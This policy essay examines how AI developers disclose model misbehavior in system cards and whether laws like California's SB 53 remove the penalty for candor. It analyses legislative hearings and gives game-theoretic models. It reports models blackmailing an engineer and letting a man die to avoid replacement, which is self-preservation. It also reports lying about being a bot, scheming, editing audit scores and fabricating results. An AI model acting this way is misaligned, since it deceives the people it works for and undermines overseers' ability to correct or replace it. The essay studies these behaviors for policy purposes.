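# Misbehavior Disclosures in AI Lawmaking, and Mandatory Reporting as a Level Playing Field

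## System cards and the cost of reporting misbehavior

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report an AI developer publishes when it releases a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what problems emerged. The developer's staff write the card, sometimes with help from outside testers, and decide which tests to run, how much space to give each result and what to leave out. Much of a typical card covers abilities and safeguards, such as how well the model writes software and how reliably it refuses to help build a weapon.

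Some cards also contain misbehavior disclosures, in which the developer reports that its model acted against the developer's or user's intentions. OpenAI published an early one about GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. During testing, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, it claimed to be a person with impaired vision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in a 2026 risk report that it publishes a system card with each model release. Its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

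In September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described both episodes in an analysis of SB 53, the bill that became the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. No law had required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish their findings. Developers that tested less, or did not publish their results, gave the staff no such episodes to describe.

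### Promises without a law behind them

Before 2026, disclosure of such findings depended on developers' goodwill and two sets of promises. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. Seven companies initially signed, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted that the text did not specify who would hold them accountable.

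Sixteen companies, including Chinese and Emirati ones, made a broader promise of public transparency at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes an exception that lets a company withhold information that would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the promise, the company should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government. A member of the British Parliament later asked what ministers were doing to make the signatories keep their commitments. The technology minister, Clark (2025), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government expected the companies to keep them and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers. Clark mentioned no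 penalty for companies that broke their commitments.

The wording of the 2023 promise matters as much as the lack of enforcement. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the best on the market at the time, so a company trailing the leaders did not have to report anything. It also let companies decide which dangerous-capability results they could responsibly disclose. Signatories agreed to examine whether models could copy themselves, but the text has no item on a model deceiving its developer. A company could arguably have followed the wording exactly and never published a finding like the one about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA.

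The signatories meant the 2023 promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Some regulation took effect on January 1, 2026, when SB 53 began to require public reports from the largest developers, but voluntary policies remained. Anthropic's web page *Voluntary Commitments* distinguishes the framework the company uses to comply with SB 53 from a safety policy it follows by choice, including where that policy goes further than the law.

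### Elicited and spontaneous misbehavior

Misbehavior disclosures come in two kinds, and much of the later argument turns on the difference.

Elicited misbehavior appears in a scenario that testers built to bring it out. Suppose testers place a model in an imaginary company, tell it that a manager will switch it off if it fails a safety audit, and leave the audit file where the model can edit it. The model changes its own score. No one is harmed, because the company and the audit do not exist. The testers may also have tried many versions of the scenario before one produced this result.

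Spontaneous misbehavior appears in ordinary use, or in a test that was not designed to elicit it. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model to reconcile a month of invoices. Two of the files will not open, so the model makes up their totals and reports that the accounts balance. The misbehavior would still be spontaneous if it had happened in a routine test of arithmetic.

An elicited finding is evidence of what a model can do under pressure, but poor evidence of how often it will do so in ordinary use. Spontaneous findings bear more directly on everyday risk, though they depend on somebody noticing, and the bookkeeper in the example might never check. SB 53 makes a similar distinction. In the Assembly committee's summary of the bill, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls can count as a reportable incident only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this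 behavior", and only if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Differences in testing effort also distort comparisons between companies. A developer that tests a hundred stressful scenarios will probably elicit more misbehavior than one that tests five, even if their models are equally well behaved. The number of misbehaviors a system card reports therefore depends on both the model and how thoroughly the developer tested it. Readers who attribute the number to the model alone will judge the more diligent company too harshly.

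### The candor penalty

The candor penalty is the loss of reputation, sales or legal safety that a developer suffers for reporting problems its rivals do not report. It can come through the press, customers, lawmakers or the courts. The evidence is stronger for some of these channels than for others, and some of the clearest comes from a document other than a system card.

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to tell investors about the risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest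 in the history of such offerings and mentioned blackmailing models in the opening lines. Anthropic had written that AI models generally, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail, but the story focused on Anthropic.

Mills also reported Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The article included the company's statement that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight, but this appeared well below the headline, where fewer readers would see it. The page counts are a weak guide to how any company's models behave, because SpaceX also has a rocket business and lawyers differ in how much detail they include.

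The evidence about customers comes from an analogous case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes a passage in the same prospectus about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic warned that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The company evidently believes that buyers respond to bad publicity, but its warning doesn't show whether a paragraph in a system card has ever lost a developer a customer.

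Lawmakers are the best-documented audience. The Assembly analysts introduced the Claude blackmail test as "an even more troubling case" and used it to illustrate the danger of losing control of AI. They added that the behavior had occurred in a research setting and that experts disagreed about the extent of the risk. How much disclosure hurts the developer depends on what lawmakers do next. A hostile letter or an investigation targets the company that published the results, while a statute spreads the burden if it binds every large company. Anthropic supported one such statute, SB 53.

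The legal worry is that if a model later causes harm, a plaintiff can cite the system card as proof that the developer knew of the tendency and released the model anyway. A rival that never ran the test has no such finding on record, although a plaintiff might well argue that it should have run the test. The State of AI, a small commentary site, made a similar argument about Anthropic's prospectus in 2026: risk factors are statements made under legal liability, and plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and unfriendly senators can use frank ones against the company. Because this is commentary, and about a document for investors, it supports the idea that disclosure creates legal risk more than it shows this happening.

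The same commentary gives the best reason to doubt that candor always hurts a developer. The State of AI argued that for five years, talk of extreme risk had done Anthropic little harm and had even helped it. Such talk set the company apart as the safety-conscious laboratory and helped it hire people, including a recruit named Coxon, who joined in 2026 because of that reputation. On this view, a frank system card is also a form of advertising. Disclosure can both harm and help a company, and a firm known for caution may gain from a disclosure that would only embarrass a firm known for something else. That would help explain why some developers keep publishing findings that others avoid. It also means that the penalty for disclosure may be larger for some developers than for others, and that some may benefit overall.

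### What a thin report can hide

The penalty matters more because readers usually cannot tell why a report omits a behavior. If a system card does not mention deception, the developer may have tested for it and found none, never tested for it, or found it and left it out.

Suppose that half of 100 models would lie to their developers under a certain test, and that the developers of 20 of them run the test and publish the results, good or bad. If lying is equally common among the tested and untested models, ten models will have a published record of lying and ten will have a clean result. The remaining 80 will have no result, although 40 of them would lie.

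A customer who avoids only the models with a bad record is left with 90 to choose from. Forty of those would lie, which is 44 percent, only slightly below the 50 percent in the full hundred. The customer has also rejected ten developers that looked for the problem and disclosed it. A more careful customer would insist on one of the ten models with a published clean result. That requires knowing which tests exist and which of them a given developer ran, and a system card with little detail may not list them. The customer cannot safely assume that a model without a published result would lie, because half of those models in the example would not.

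Real tests are also less reliable than the one in the example. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviors, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". A clean result from a thorough developer is still better evidence than no result, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if models could not hide what testers are looking for.

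In 2025, the California Assembly committee's staff wrote in their analysis of SB 53 that the level of detail in model cards differs greatly between developers, and that this can lead readers to wrongly conclude that certain models are "inherently safer or better". The staff did not rank the developers or say which cards they had in mind, so the remark rests on their judgment. Three months earlier, an expert group had reported a similar problem to Governor Gavin Newsom. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency and that there was "systemic opacity in key areas". It listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which the public lacked information.

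A developer that publishes a long system card can be open about one subject and still withhold information a particular reader needs about another. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies item by item on what they disclose. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave Anthropic a point for explaining how it collects data from the web, based on its Claude 4 system card. Anthropic received zero on the item about which public datasets it relied on most, because it treats that information as proprietary.

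In the made-up example, a rule that made every developer run the test and publish the result would expose all 50 models that lie, and no company would stand out merely for having tested. Supporters of mandatory reporting make roughly this case, known as the level-playing-field argument, for laws such as SB 53. It assumes that developers would run comparable tests with comparable effort, which a law may or may not be able to ensure. The remaining questions are what officials do with a misbehavior disclosure and whether requiring every large developer to report removes the penalty for being candid.

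## Lawmakers cite system cards, May to September 2025

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Three of its paragraphs describe the model trying to blackmail an engineer. Within two months, members of Congress and legislative staff in California had described the incident too. Their accounts differ from Anthropic's, and from each other, in ways that affect how dangerous the model sounds.

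### The blackmail test

Anthropic's testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also told the model in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

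Anthropic reported that the model chose blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described a replacement that was more capable and shared the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but the company gave no number. Earlier Claude models had also chosen blackmail, less often but in "a noticeable fraction of episodes".

The 84 percent figure is how often Claude Opus 4 chose to blackmail the engineer when its only other option was to accept its replacement and its instructions had it consider its own goals. The testers removed other options to bring out the extreme behavior. According to Anthropic, the model strongly prefers to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers.

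Anthropic also wrote in the card that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit". This is compatible with the 84 percent figure, because the testers had trouble finding situations that made the model behave this way, but once they had built one, it did so in most runs.

Anthropic added that the model nearly always described its actions openly and that the behavior did not appear to reflect a tendency in ordinary use. Overall, it judged that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk. It allowed for "some potential increase in risk" because the new model was more capable and people would probably give it more powerful tools.

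The test was part of what Anthropic called its first broad alignment assessment, which looked for hidden goals, deception and similar problems. The company's earlier models also tended to blackmail, but it published the finding with the first model it had examined this broadly.

The same card included a more alarming finding from Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic had hired to test an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates when deception was useful to it, and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, a problem it said it had largely fixed before release. Neither the House members nor the California analysts mentioned Apollo's advice. The blackmail was easier to explain, and the model that Anthropic released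 had done it.

Other developers were publishing less that lawmakers could cite. Fortune (2025) noted in the week of the release that Anthropic had launched its models with a full safety report. In the preceding months, critics had faulted both Google and OpenAI for publishing model cards late or not at all.

### The House hearing of June 25

In June, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why the United States should lead in AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, was the only one of the three witnesses who came from an AI developer. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that Clark brought up the system card's blackmail test himself, in his opening statement.

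Clark described the setting fairly. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told the members, both aloud and in writing, that the company in the test was fictional, that Anthropic had elicited the behavior in "an extreme experimental situation", and that it had not yet appeared in the real world. Clark omitted the 84 percent figure, the prompt about long-term consequences, and the removal of every other option, and called the engineer an executive. Clark also said that models from every major AI lab behaved in similar ways when tested, which goes beyond the card's account, where Claude is compared only with earlier Claude models.

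Clark used the example to argue that Congress should pay for more federal testing of AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department. He named blackmail as one of the risks it should test for. The written testimony also covered a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused to answer four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. The committee's evidence about DeepSeek therefore also came from Anthropic, which is one reason a neutral tester would have been useful.

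Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up a second experiment, which Anthropic had published the week before. In it, an AI called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it, and had a chance to let Kyle die. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models into extreme edge cases, and that they sometimes take actions the company then has to study and publish. Krishnamoorthi asked whether that meant yes, and Clark said it did. Neither man mentioned Clark's earlier remark that other companies' models behave in similar ways, so the discussion stayed on Anthropic.

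Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then returned to the blackmail test, which he had read about in Clark's newsletter. He was unsure of the product, calling it "ChatGPT 4, Claude", mixing the names of rival companies' products. Dunn stressed that it was an experiment, but said the model had tried to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". Anthropic's description of the test contains no such instruction. It does describe an instruction telling the model to think about long-term consequences for its goals, which if anything would encourage it to resist shutdown. Dunn was disturbed that the model had used the damaging information without checking it. He asked whether a computer might one day use its owner's banking data, for example, against them, and added, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

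Clark said no, because AI companies "do this safety research and publish it openly", increasingly with parts of the government. Clark added that Congress should make sure American companies keep publishing and should look for the same behavior in Chinese models, where nobody would otherwise hear of it.

This is a weak answer to Dunn's question, because publication lets people find out that a model blackmails but doesn't stop it from doing so. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi agreed that companies should publish more of this research, but objected that Clark had not explained why Dunn shouldn't worry, and accused Anthropic of knowing that matters were worse than it let on. Clark's assurance that Americans would hear about problems in American models also depended on companies' willingness to publish, and Fortune had reported a month earlier that two of the largest had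 released system cards late or omitted them.

Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown how to plant such a "sleeper agent" in a model, and that checking a single model for one would take a team about a month. According to the transcript, Dunn said "I am not sure I feel a lot better" only after this second answer. The commentator Peter Wildeford merged the two questions in his summary, which thezvi reproduced, so the remark seems to refer to the blackmail answer as well.

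The test came up again when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and development. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. He was describing the model's behavior in general, while the card's 84 percent figure for the same model comes from a scenario built to produce blackmail.

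### Two versions of the Assembly analysis

California's legislators received written accounts of the test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which its staff prepared for a hearing on September 11, reuses much of the committee's July 16 analysis. Both discuss loss of control, the danger that an AI system will act beyond the control of the people responsible for it, and both end their list of examples with the blackmail of the engineer.

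The staff wrote in July that the model "blackmailed the engineer" and in September that it had "indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer". They gave no reason for the change. Anthropic's verb, "attempt", falls between the two in strength. The model made threats, which is more than an intention, but no real engineer received one.

Both versions make clear that the behavior came from an experiment, but both omit the 84 percent figure, the prompt about long-term consequences, the narrowing of the model's options and the word "fictional". The staff wrote that the researchers had disclosed the engineer's affair to the model, so a hurried reader could easily think the engineer and the affair were real. They also attributed the behavior to "Claude 4", a name that covers two models. Anthropic had aimed its assessment only at Claude Opus 4, and in the tests it ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet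 4, it found that this model tended to behave much better.

The omitted 84 percent figure might have worried legislators more, though they might have worried less if they had also known that the testers had closed off every ethical route. Leaving out both details made the story milder than the figure alone would have, but nobody could use it to judge how likely the behavior was.

The staff handled OpenAI's disclosure in a similar way. They wrote that the CAPTCHA episode happened "during testing" and kept its main points, but left out who did the testing. OpenAI's card credits the work to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with early access to GPT-4, and reports that the model was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own. Legislators could have learned from that finding how far the model was from escaping control in 2023.

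### Who supplied the examples

The September passage on loss of control contains five examples of AI systems misbehaving. Elsewhere in the analysis, the staff described chatbots that posed as people on Reddit and a drug-design system that produced chemical weapons, but researchers had assigned those tasks.

Two of the five come from developers' system cards. Two more come from outside studies, one by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research and one on cheating at chess, which the staff cited through an article in *Time*. The fifth, about a video game, comes from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*.

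| Misbehavior described | Where the staff found it | Kind of source | Model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system collects points in a boat-racing game by circling, colliding and catching fire | Christian's book | Book, about an experiment by Dario Amodei | None |
| A model tries to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA and lies about being a bot | OpenAI's system card | Developer's card | GPT-4 |
| A model due for replacement puts its own code where the new version should go | Meinke and colleagues | Outside study | None |
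| Models losing at chess hack their opponent to make it forfeit | Article in *Time* | Outside study | None |
| A model turns to blackmail to avoid replacement | Anthropic's system card | Developer's card | Claude 4 |

By this count, developers' cards and outside studies supplied equal numbers of examples. One would expect a less even split if lawmakers depended on the developer that disclosed the most for their evidence, but five examples chosen by one committee's staff cannot establish a general pattern.

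The last column is more lopsided. The staff named a model only when its own developer had published the finding. For the outside studies, they wrote "an AI model" and "AI models", although both studies had named the models they tested. The staff probably didn't intend to favor any company, since a system card has the product's name in its title and a study of several models does not. Still, a legislator who read the passage would have learned of misbehavior by one OpenAI product and one Anthropic product, and might not have connected any other company with the problem.

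The staff mention Anthropic a second time in their account of the boat race, where they correctly introduce Amodei as the company's co-founder and chief executive. Christian's book, however, came out in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

The staff's passage treated the blackmail test more seriously than SB 53 would have. Under the bill's exception for elicited behavior, Anthropic would not have had to report the result as a deception incident.

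### Company findings at second hand

Developers' statements also reached the legislature through the California Report, an expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned. In the July analysis, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, cited the report's emphasis on growing evidence of severe harm from "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Part of that evidence came from the companies.

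The committee's staff took two examples from the report that had originally appeared in developers' system cards. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong enough to pass an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a version in the next few months might reach the critical level. OpenAI had written that several biology tests indicated its o3 and o4-mini models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both disclosures concern ability rather than misbehavior, but they show that Google and OpenAI also published uncomfortable findings and that legislators used them.

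The experts had a practical reason to rely on such statements. They wrote, in a passage that the staff quoted in both analyses, that frontier labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". They also called for independent evaluators, arguing that company reporting was not enough because developers alone could not fully understand the technology. But an expert report repeated a sentence from Google's card, and a legislative analysis then repeated it from the report, so the sentence looked more authoritative each time even though no one had done a new test.

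The staff used the two quotations to argue that the thresholds at which a developer considers a model dangerous deserve public attention, and Wiener agreed to amend the bill so that large developers would have to disclose theirs. Two companies' candor thus helped produce a proposed duty for all of the largest developers. The blackmail story had no such effect. The September analysis omits both quotations and Wiener's reference to the report but keeps the blackmail and CAPTCHA stories.

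### Consequences for the developers cited

At the June hearing, no member proposed measures against Anthropic. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, began by thanking the company for its "thoughtful approach to AI safety and jobs". Representative Johnson said the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", but asked about data centers and China. Representative Hinson asked the most pointed question about the company itself, which was unrelated to test results. Hinson raised possible conflicts of interest because members of Anthropic's team had worked for the Biden administration and for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

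Some reputational harm is still likely. At the hearing, a company witness agreed on the official record that an AI had chosen to let a man die, and clips of that moment can circulate without the words "in extreme circumstances". Dunn confused Claude with ChatGPT, which suggests that part of the harm may fall on a company that had not published the finding. The records of that summer show no lost sale or legal claim from either effect.

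Lawmakers who drew conclusions from the tests usually applied them to the whole industry. Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI needed at least some mandatory third-party checks, even if these only confirmed that a company had met its own standards. Clark thought it was too early for this because the government and the industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Anthropic was more willing to accept mandatory disclosure, and by September it supported SB 53.

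The Assembly staff used Anthropic's blackmail test to explain the need for a bill covering every large developer, including Anthropic's competitors. In the letter the staff quoted, the business groups that wanted the bill changed did not dispute the test. They objected to the bill's focus on large companies, its handling of trade secrets and the size of its penalties.

Reporting had a more direct consequence later that year. In a November letter, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify after the company reported that attackers had manipulated Claude-based tools to automate much of a cyber-espionage campaign. This was misuse by people, so it is weak evidence of how officials treat a model that misbehaves by itself. The committee was polite and recognized Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign, but it also asked the company to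 confirm by December 3 that it would appear at a hearing two weeks later.

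## The argument that a mandate levels the field

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days before the Assembly committee's hearing. Anthropic (2025) warned that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete", and said the bill would let them compete on "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". The company sent legislators a letter with almost the same wording, which the committee's staff reprinted in their analysis.

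Anthropic wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own, and it accused no rival of hiding anything. It warned mainly that competition would weaken these practices in the future, because a developer that disclosed less could gain on those that disclosed more.

Senator Wiener had been making a related argument since July, when he added the transparency duties to the bill. His press release that month, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the duties as a way to codify developers' voluntary agreements and "establish a level playing field for AI development". His *What They Are Saying*, from the week after the bill passed, repeated the claim and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had made such commitments. Because nobody enforced these commitments, a company that kept its word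 took on a burden that others could avoid. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes a finding that developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

### Two developers with the same bad news

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar models, and each finds in testing that its model sometimes deceives users. Each must decide whether to publish the finding. The table shows each developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with both staying silent. The numbers are illustrative.

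| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −6, B gets 2 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 2, B gets −6 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both publish, each gains 1, because customers and officials trust the industry more and neither model looks worse than the other. If only A publishes, A loses 6 through bad headlines, lost contracts and perhaps a hostile hearing, while B gains 2 because some of A's customers switch to B.

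If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −6 by publishing. If B publishes, A gets 2 by staying silent and 1 by publishing. Silence is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would get 1 if both published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a law required both developers to publish and both obeyed it, each would get a payoff of 1, and neither would lose customers to the other for being honest. On these numbers, the companies themselves should want the law. This is unusual, because regulation more often burdens companies to benefit someone else.

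Real developers release models repeatedly, which could let them sustain disclosure without a law. Suppose A and B each publish with every release as long as the other published last time. If B goes silent, it gains 2 once and then nothing from later releases, because A stops publishing too. If B keeps publishing, it gains 1 each time, and its total is higher from the third release onward. This may help explain why several developers published system cards before any law required them to. But A can respond only if it notices B's silence, and a thin system card may not reveal that B left anything out.

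### How large a fine would have to be

The mandate produces the better outcome only if developers obey it. Suppose the fine for hiding a finding is $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, and the state has a 20 percent chance of catching a developer that hides one. The expected fine is 20 percent of $1 million, or 0.2 in the table's units. If B obeys, A gets 1 by obeying and an average of 1.8 by hiding, after subtracting the expected fine, so A hides. B has the same incentive, so both stay silent, as they would without the mandate.

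At the same rate of detection, if A expected B to obey, the fine would have to exceed $5 million for A to prefer obeying. If A expected B to hide, obeying would leave A with −6, and the fine would have to exceed $30 million to make hiding worse. For fines between $5 million and $30 million, both companies will obey if each expects the other to obey, and both will hide if each expects the other to hide. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million, which would fall within this range.

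However, a developer that hides a finding risks more than the fine. If exposure also cost A $10 million in lost business, the expected cost of hiding would be 20 percent of $11 million, or $2.2 million, and A would obey as long as it expected B to. A small fine may therefore be enough, depending on how severely customers punish concealment. SB 53 also protects certain safety employees who report violations, which should improve the chance of detection.

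### Why silence can protect a company

Older economic theory suggests that a mandate should often be unnecessary, because buyers will draw their own conclusions from silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box vaguely but can't lie, since anyone can count the apples afterward. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". They conclude that a box with no label is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true number.

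Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the missing information is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sellers with the best products disclose first, then the best of those remaining, until only the worst have any reason to stay silent and buyers know who they are. Economists call this unraveling.

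The same logic would change the outcome in the earlier example of 100 models, half of which would lie to their developers under a certain test. If readers knew that all 100 developers had run the test, the 50 with clean results would publish them, and readers would infer that the other 50 had bad results. Publishing a bad result would then do a developer no further harm.

Unraveling requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information from shareholders. In one, shareholders cannot tell whether a manager has learned anything, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news. Readers of system cards are in much the same position. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on how sellers in other markets disclose quality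 and concludes that unraveling often does not occur in practice.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares the two kinds of disclosure when firms can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 60 developers each have a model whose expected damage is equally likely to be $1, $5 or $9 per customer. Thirty developers can test cheaply, and they do. Ten learn that their figure is $1, ten that it is $5 and ten that it is $9. The other 30 find the test too expensive and know only the average, $5.

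The developers at $1 and $5 publish their results. The ten at $9 keep quiet and blend in with the 30 that never tested. A customer who sees no result can only work out the average for these 40 developers:

(30 × $5 + 10 × $9) ÷ 40 = $6

The ten most dangerous models therefore look like $6 models instead of $9 ones, while the untested models look slightly worse than they are on average. Developers of $5 models are right to publish, since silence would make their models look like $6 ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, as Grossman expected, but they can reasonably be only so suspicious, because some silent developers have not tested their models. Polinsky and Shavell describe the informed firms that stay silent as riding "on the coattails" of the firms that know nothing.

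This theory explains thin system cards better than frank ones. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, no firm voluntarily publishes seriously bad news, but Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2025. The model leaves out companies' interest in being known for candor and researchers' interest in publishing their work. It also assumes that customers respond to risk only by deciding whether to buy. Polinsky and Shavell note in their closing remarks that customers who know about a risk may also take precautions, which gives firms another reason to investigate and disclose it, but they still expect firms to hide sufficiently bad results.

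### How a duty to report can reduce testing

In the example with 60 developers, a duty to publish test results could solve the problem by exposing the ten models at $9, but only if the developers keep testing. They may stop once they have to publish whatever they find.

Suppose that a developer's profit per customer falls by $1 for each $1 of damage that customers expect from its model. While disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests can conceal a $9 result, and customers then expect $6 of damage, as they do when a developer doesn't test. A developer that tests therefore has an equal chance of customers expecting $1, $5 or $6 of damage, which averages $4. That is $2 less than if it doesn't test, so testing is worth $2 per customer, and the developers that can test for less than that do so.

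Once disclosure is mandatory, customers will value a tested model at $1, $5 or $9, depending on its results, for an average of $5. They will also value an untested model at $5, because they now take silence to mean that the developer has no results. Testing therefore gains the developer nothing on average. If it costs anything, nobody tests, and customers who used to see 20 published results see none.

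The simple example exaggerates the effect. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing keeps some value under a mandate because a firm that knows its product's risk can choose a more profitable price. But that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so firms learn less. The economists found that either system can be better for society, and they could not find a simple rule for choosing between them. A mandate reveals the bad results that firms have, while voluntary disclosure encourages more testing and so reveals more good results.

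*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) contains an earlier and more paradoxical result. In its model, testing is free, and a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a mandate, buyers know that any seller could have tested, so they treat silence as a sign of a bad result. Under a mandate, a seller can say that it has no results, and buyers have reason to believe it because concealing results would be illegal. Tests of frontier AI models are not free, so Polinsky and Shavell's version, which includes testing costs, fits them better.

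Neither theory fully includes the candor penalty. Polinsky and Shavell gave each firm a different product so that one firm's disclosures would not affect another's sales. The two-developer example is about that effect, and a small change to it shows what rivalry adds.

Even if A and B always obey the duty to publish, they face the same dilemma over how hard to look for deception. A developer that looks hard finds it and has to report it, while one that runs a few easy tests finds nothing to report. The payoffs are the same as in the original table: if both look hard, each gets 1; if only A does, A gets −6 and B gets 2; and if neither does, both get 0. Each developer therefore does better with easy tests whatever the other does. This time a larger fine would not help, because a developer that never found the deception has not concealed it.

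### What the argument depends on

In the two-developer example, a mandate would give each company the payoff of 1 that supporters promise only if it covered both developers. If it covers only A, A must publish while B stays silent, and A gets −6. A would be better off with no law. Anthropic called SB 53's computing-power threshold an acceptable starting point, but acknowledged the risk that "some powerful models may not be covered".

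The developers also have to count the same things. Suppose A reports every time its model lied about its own work, and B reports only lies that could contribute to a catastrophe. A reports 40 cases and B reports none. Both might be obeying the law, but a customer would see much the same result if B had concealed everything. Dranove and Jin list standardized measurement among the features that make disclosure useful, because it lets buyers compare sellers. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that SB 53 sets no particular standards for its public disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

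SB 53 gives a common definition of the deception that developers must report to the state. Senator Scott Wiener offered the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its controls against building a bioweapon are working. The developer would have to report the lie if it materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The bill exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the state anonymizes its annual summaries of them. Because customers never see the reports, they can't abandon a developer over them, which should make the candor penalty much smaller. But they also can't use the reports to choose a safer model.

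A duty to test would address developers that avoid looking for misbehavior. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could perfectly control how much firms learn about their products, it should require them to disclose everything they know. In practice, testing rules are limited. American manufacturers must test a bicycle's brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for toxic smoke.

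A testing rule for AI would have the same kind of limits. If it required one version of the blackmail test, developers could learn to prevent blackmail in that scenario and never examine similar behavior elsewhere. The rule would have to address the number and variety of scenarios, and officials would need to revise it often. SB 53 has a partial substitute, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, including by running any tests they promise there. But developers write their own frameworks, so one that wants to avoid awkward findings can promise less testing. Anthropic proposed that a future law require more detail about the tests developers run. This would help readers see which developers had looked hard for misbehavior, but it would not require any developer to do so.

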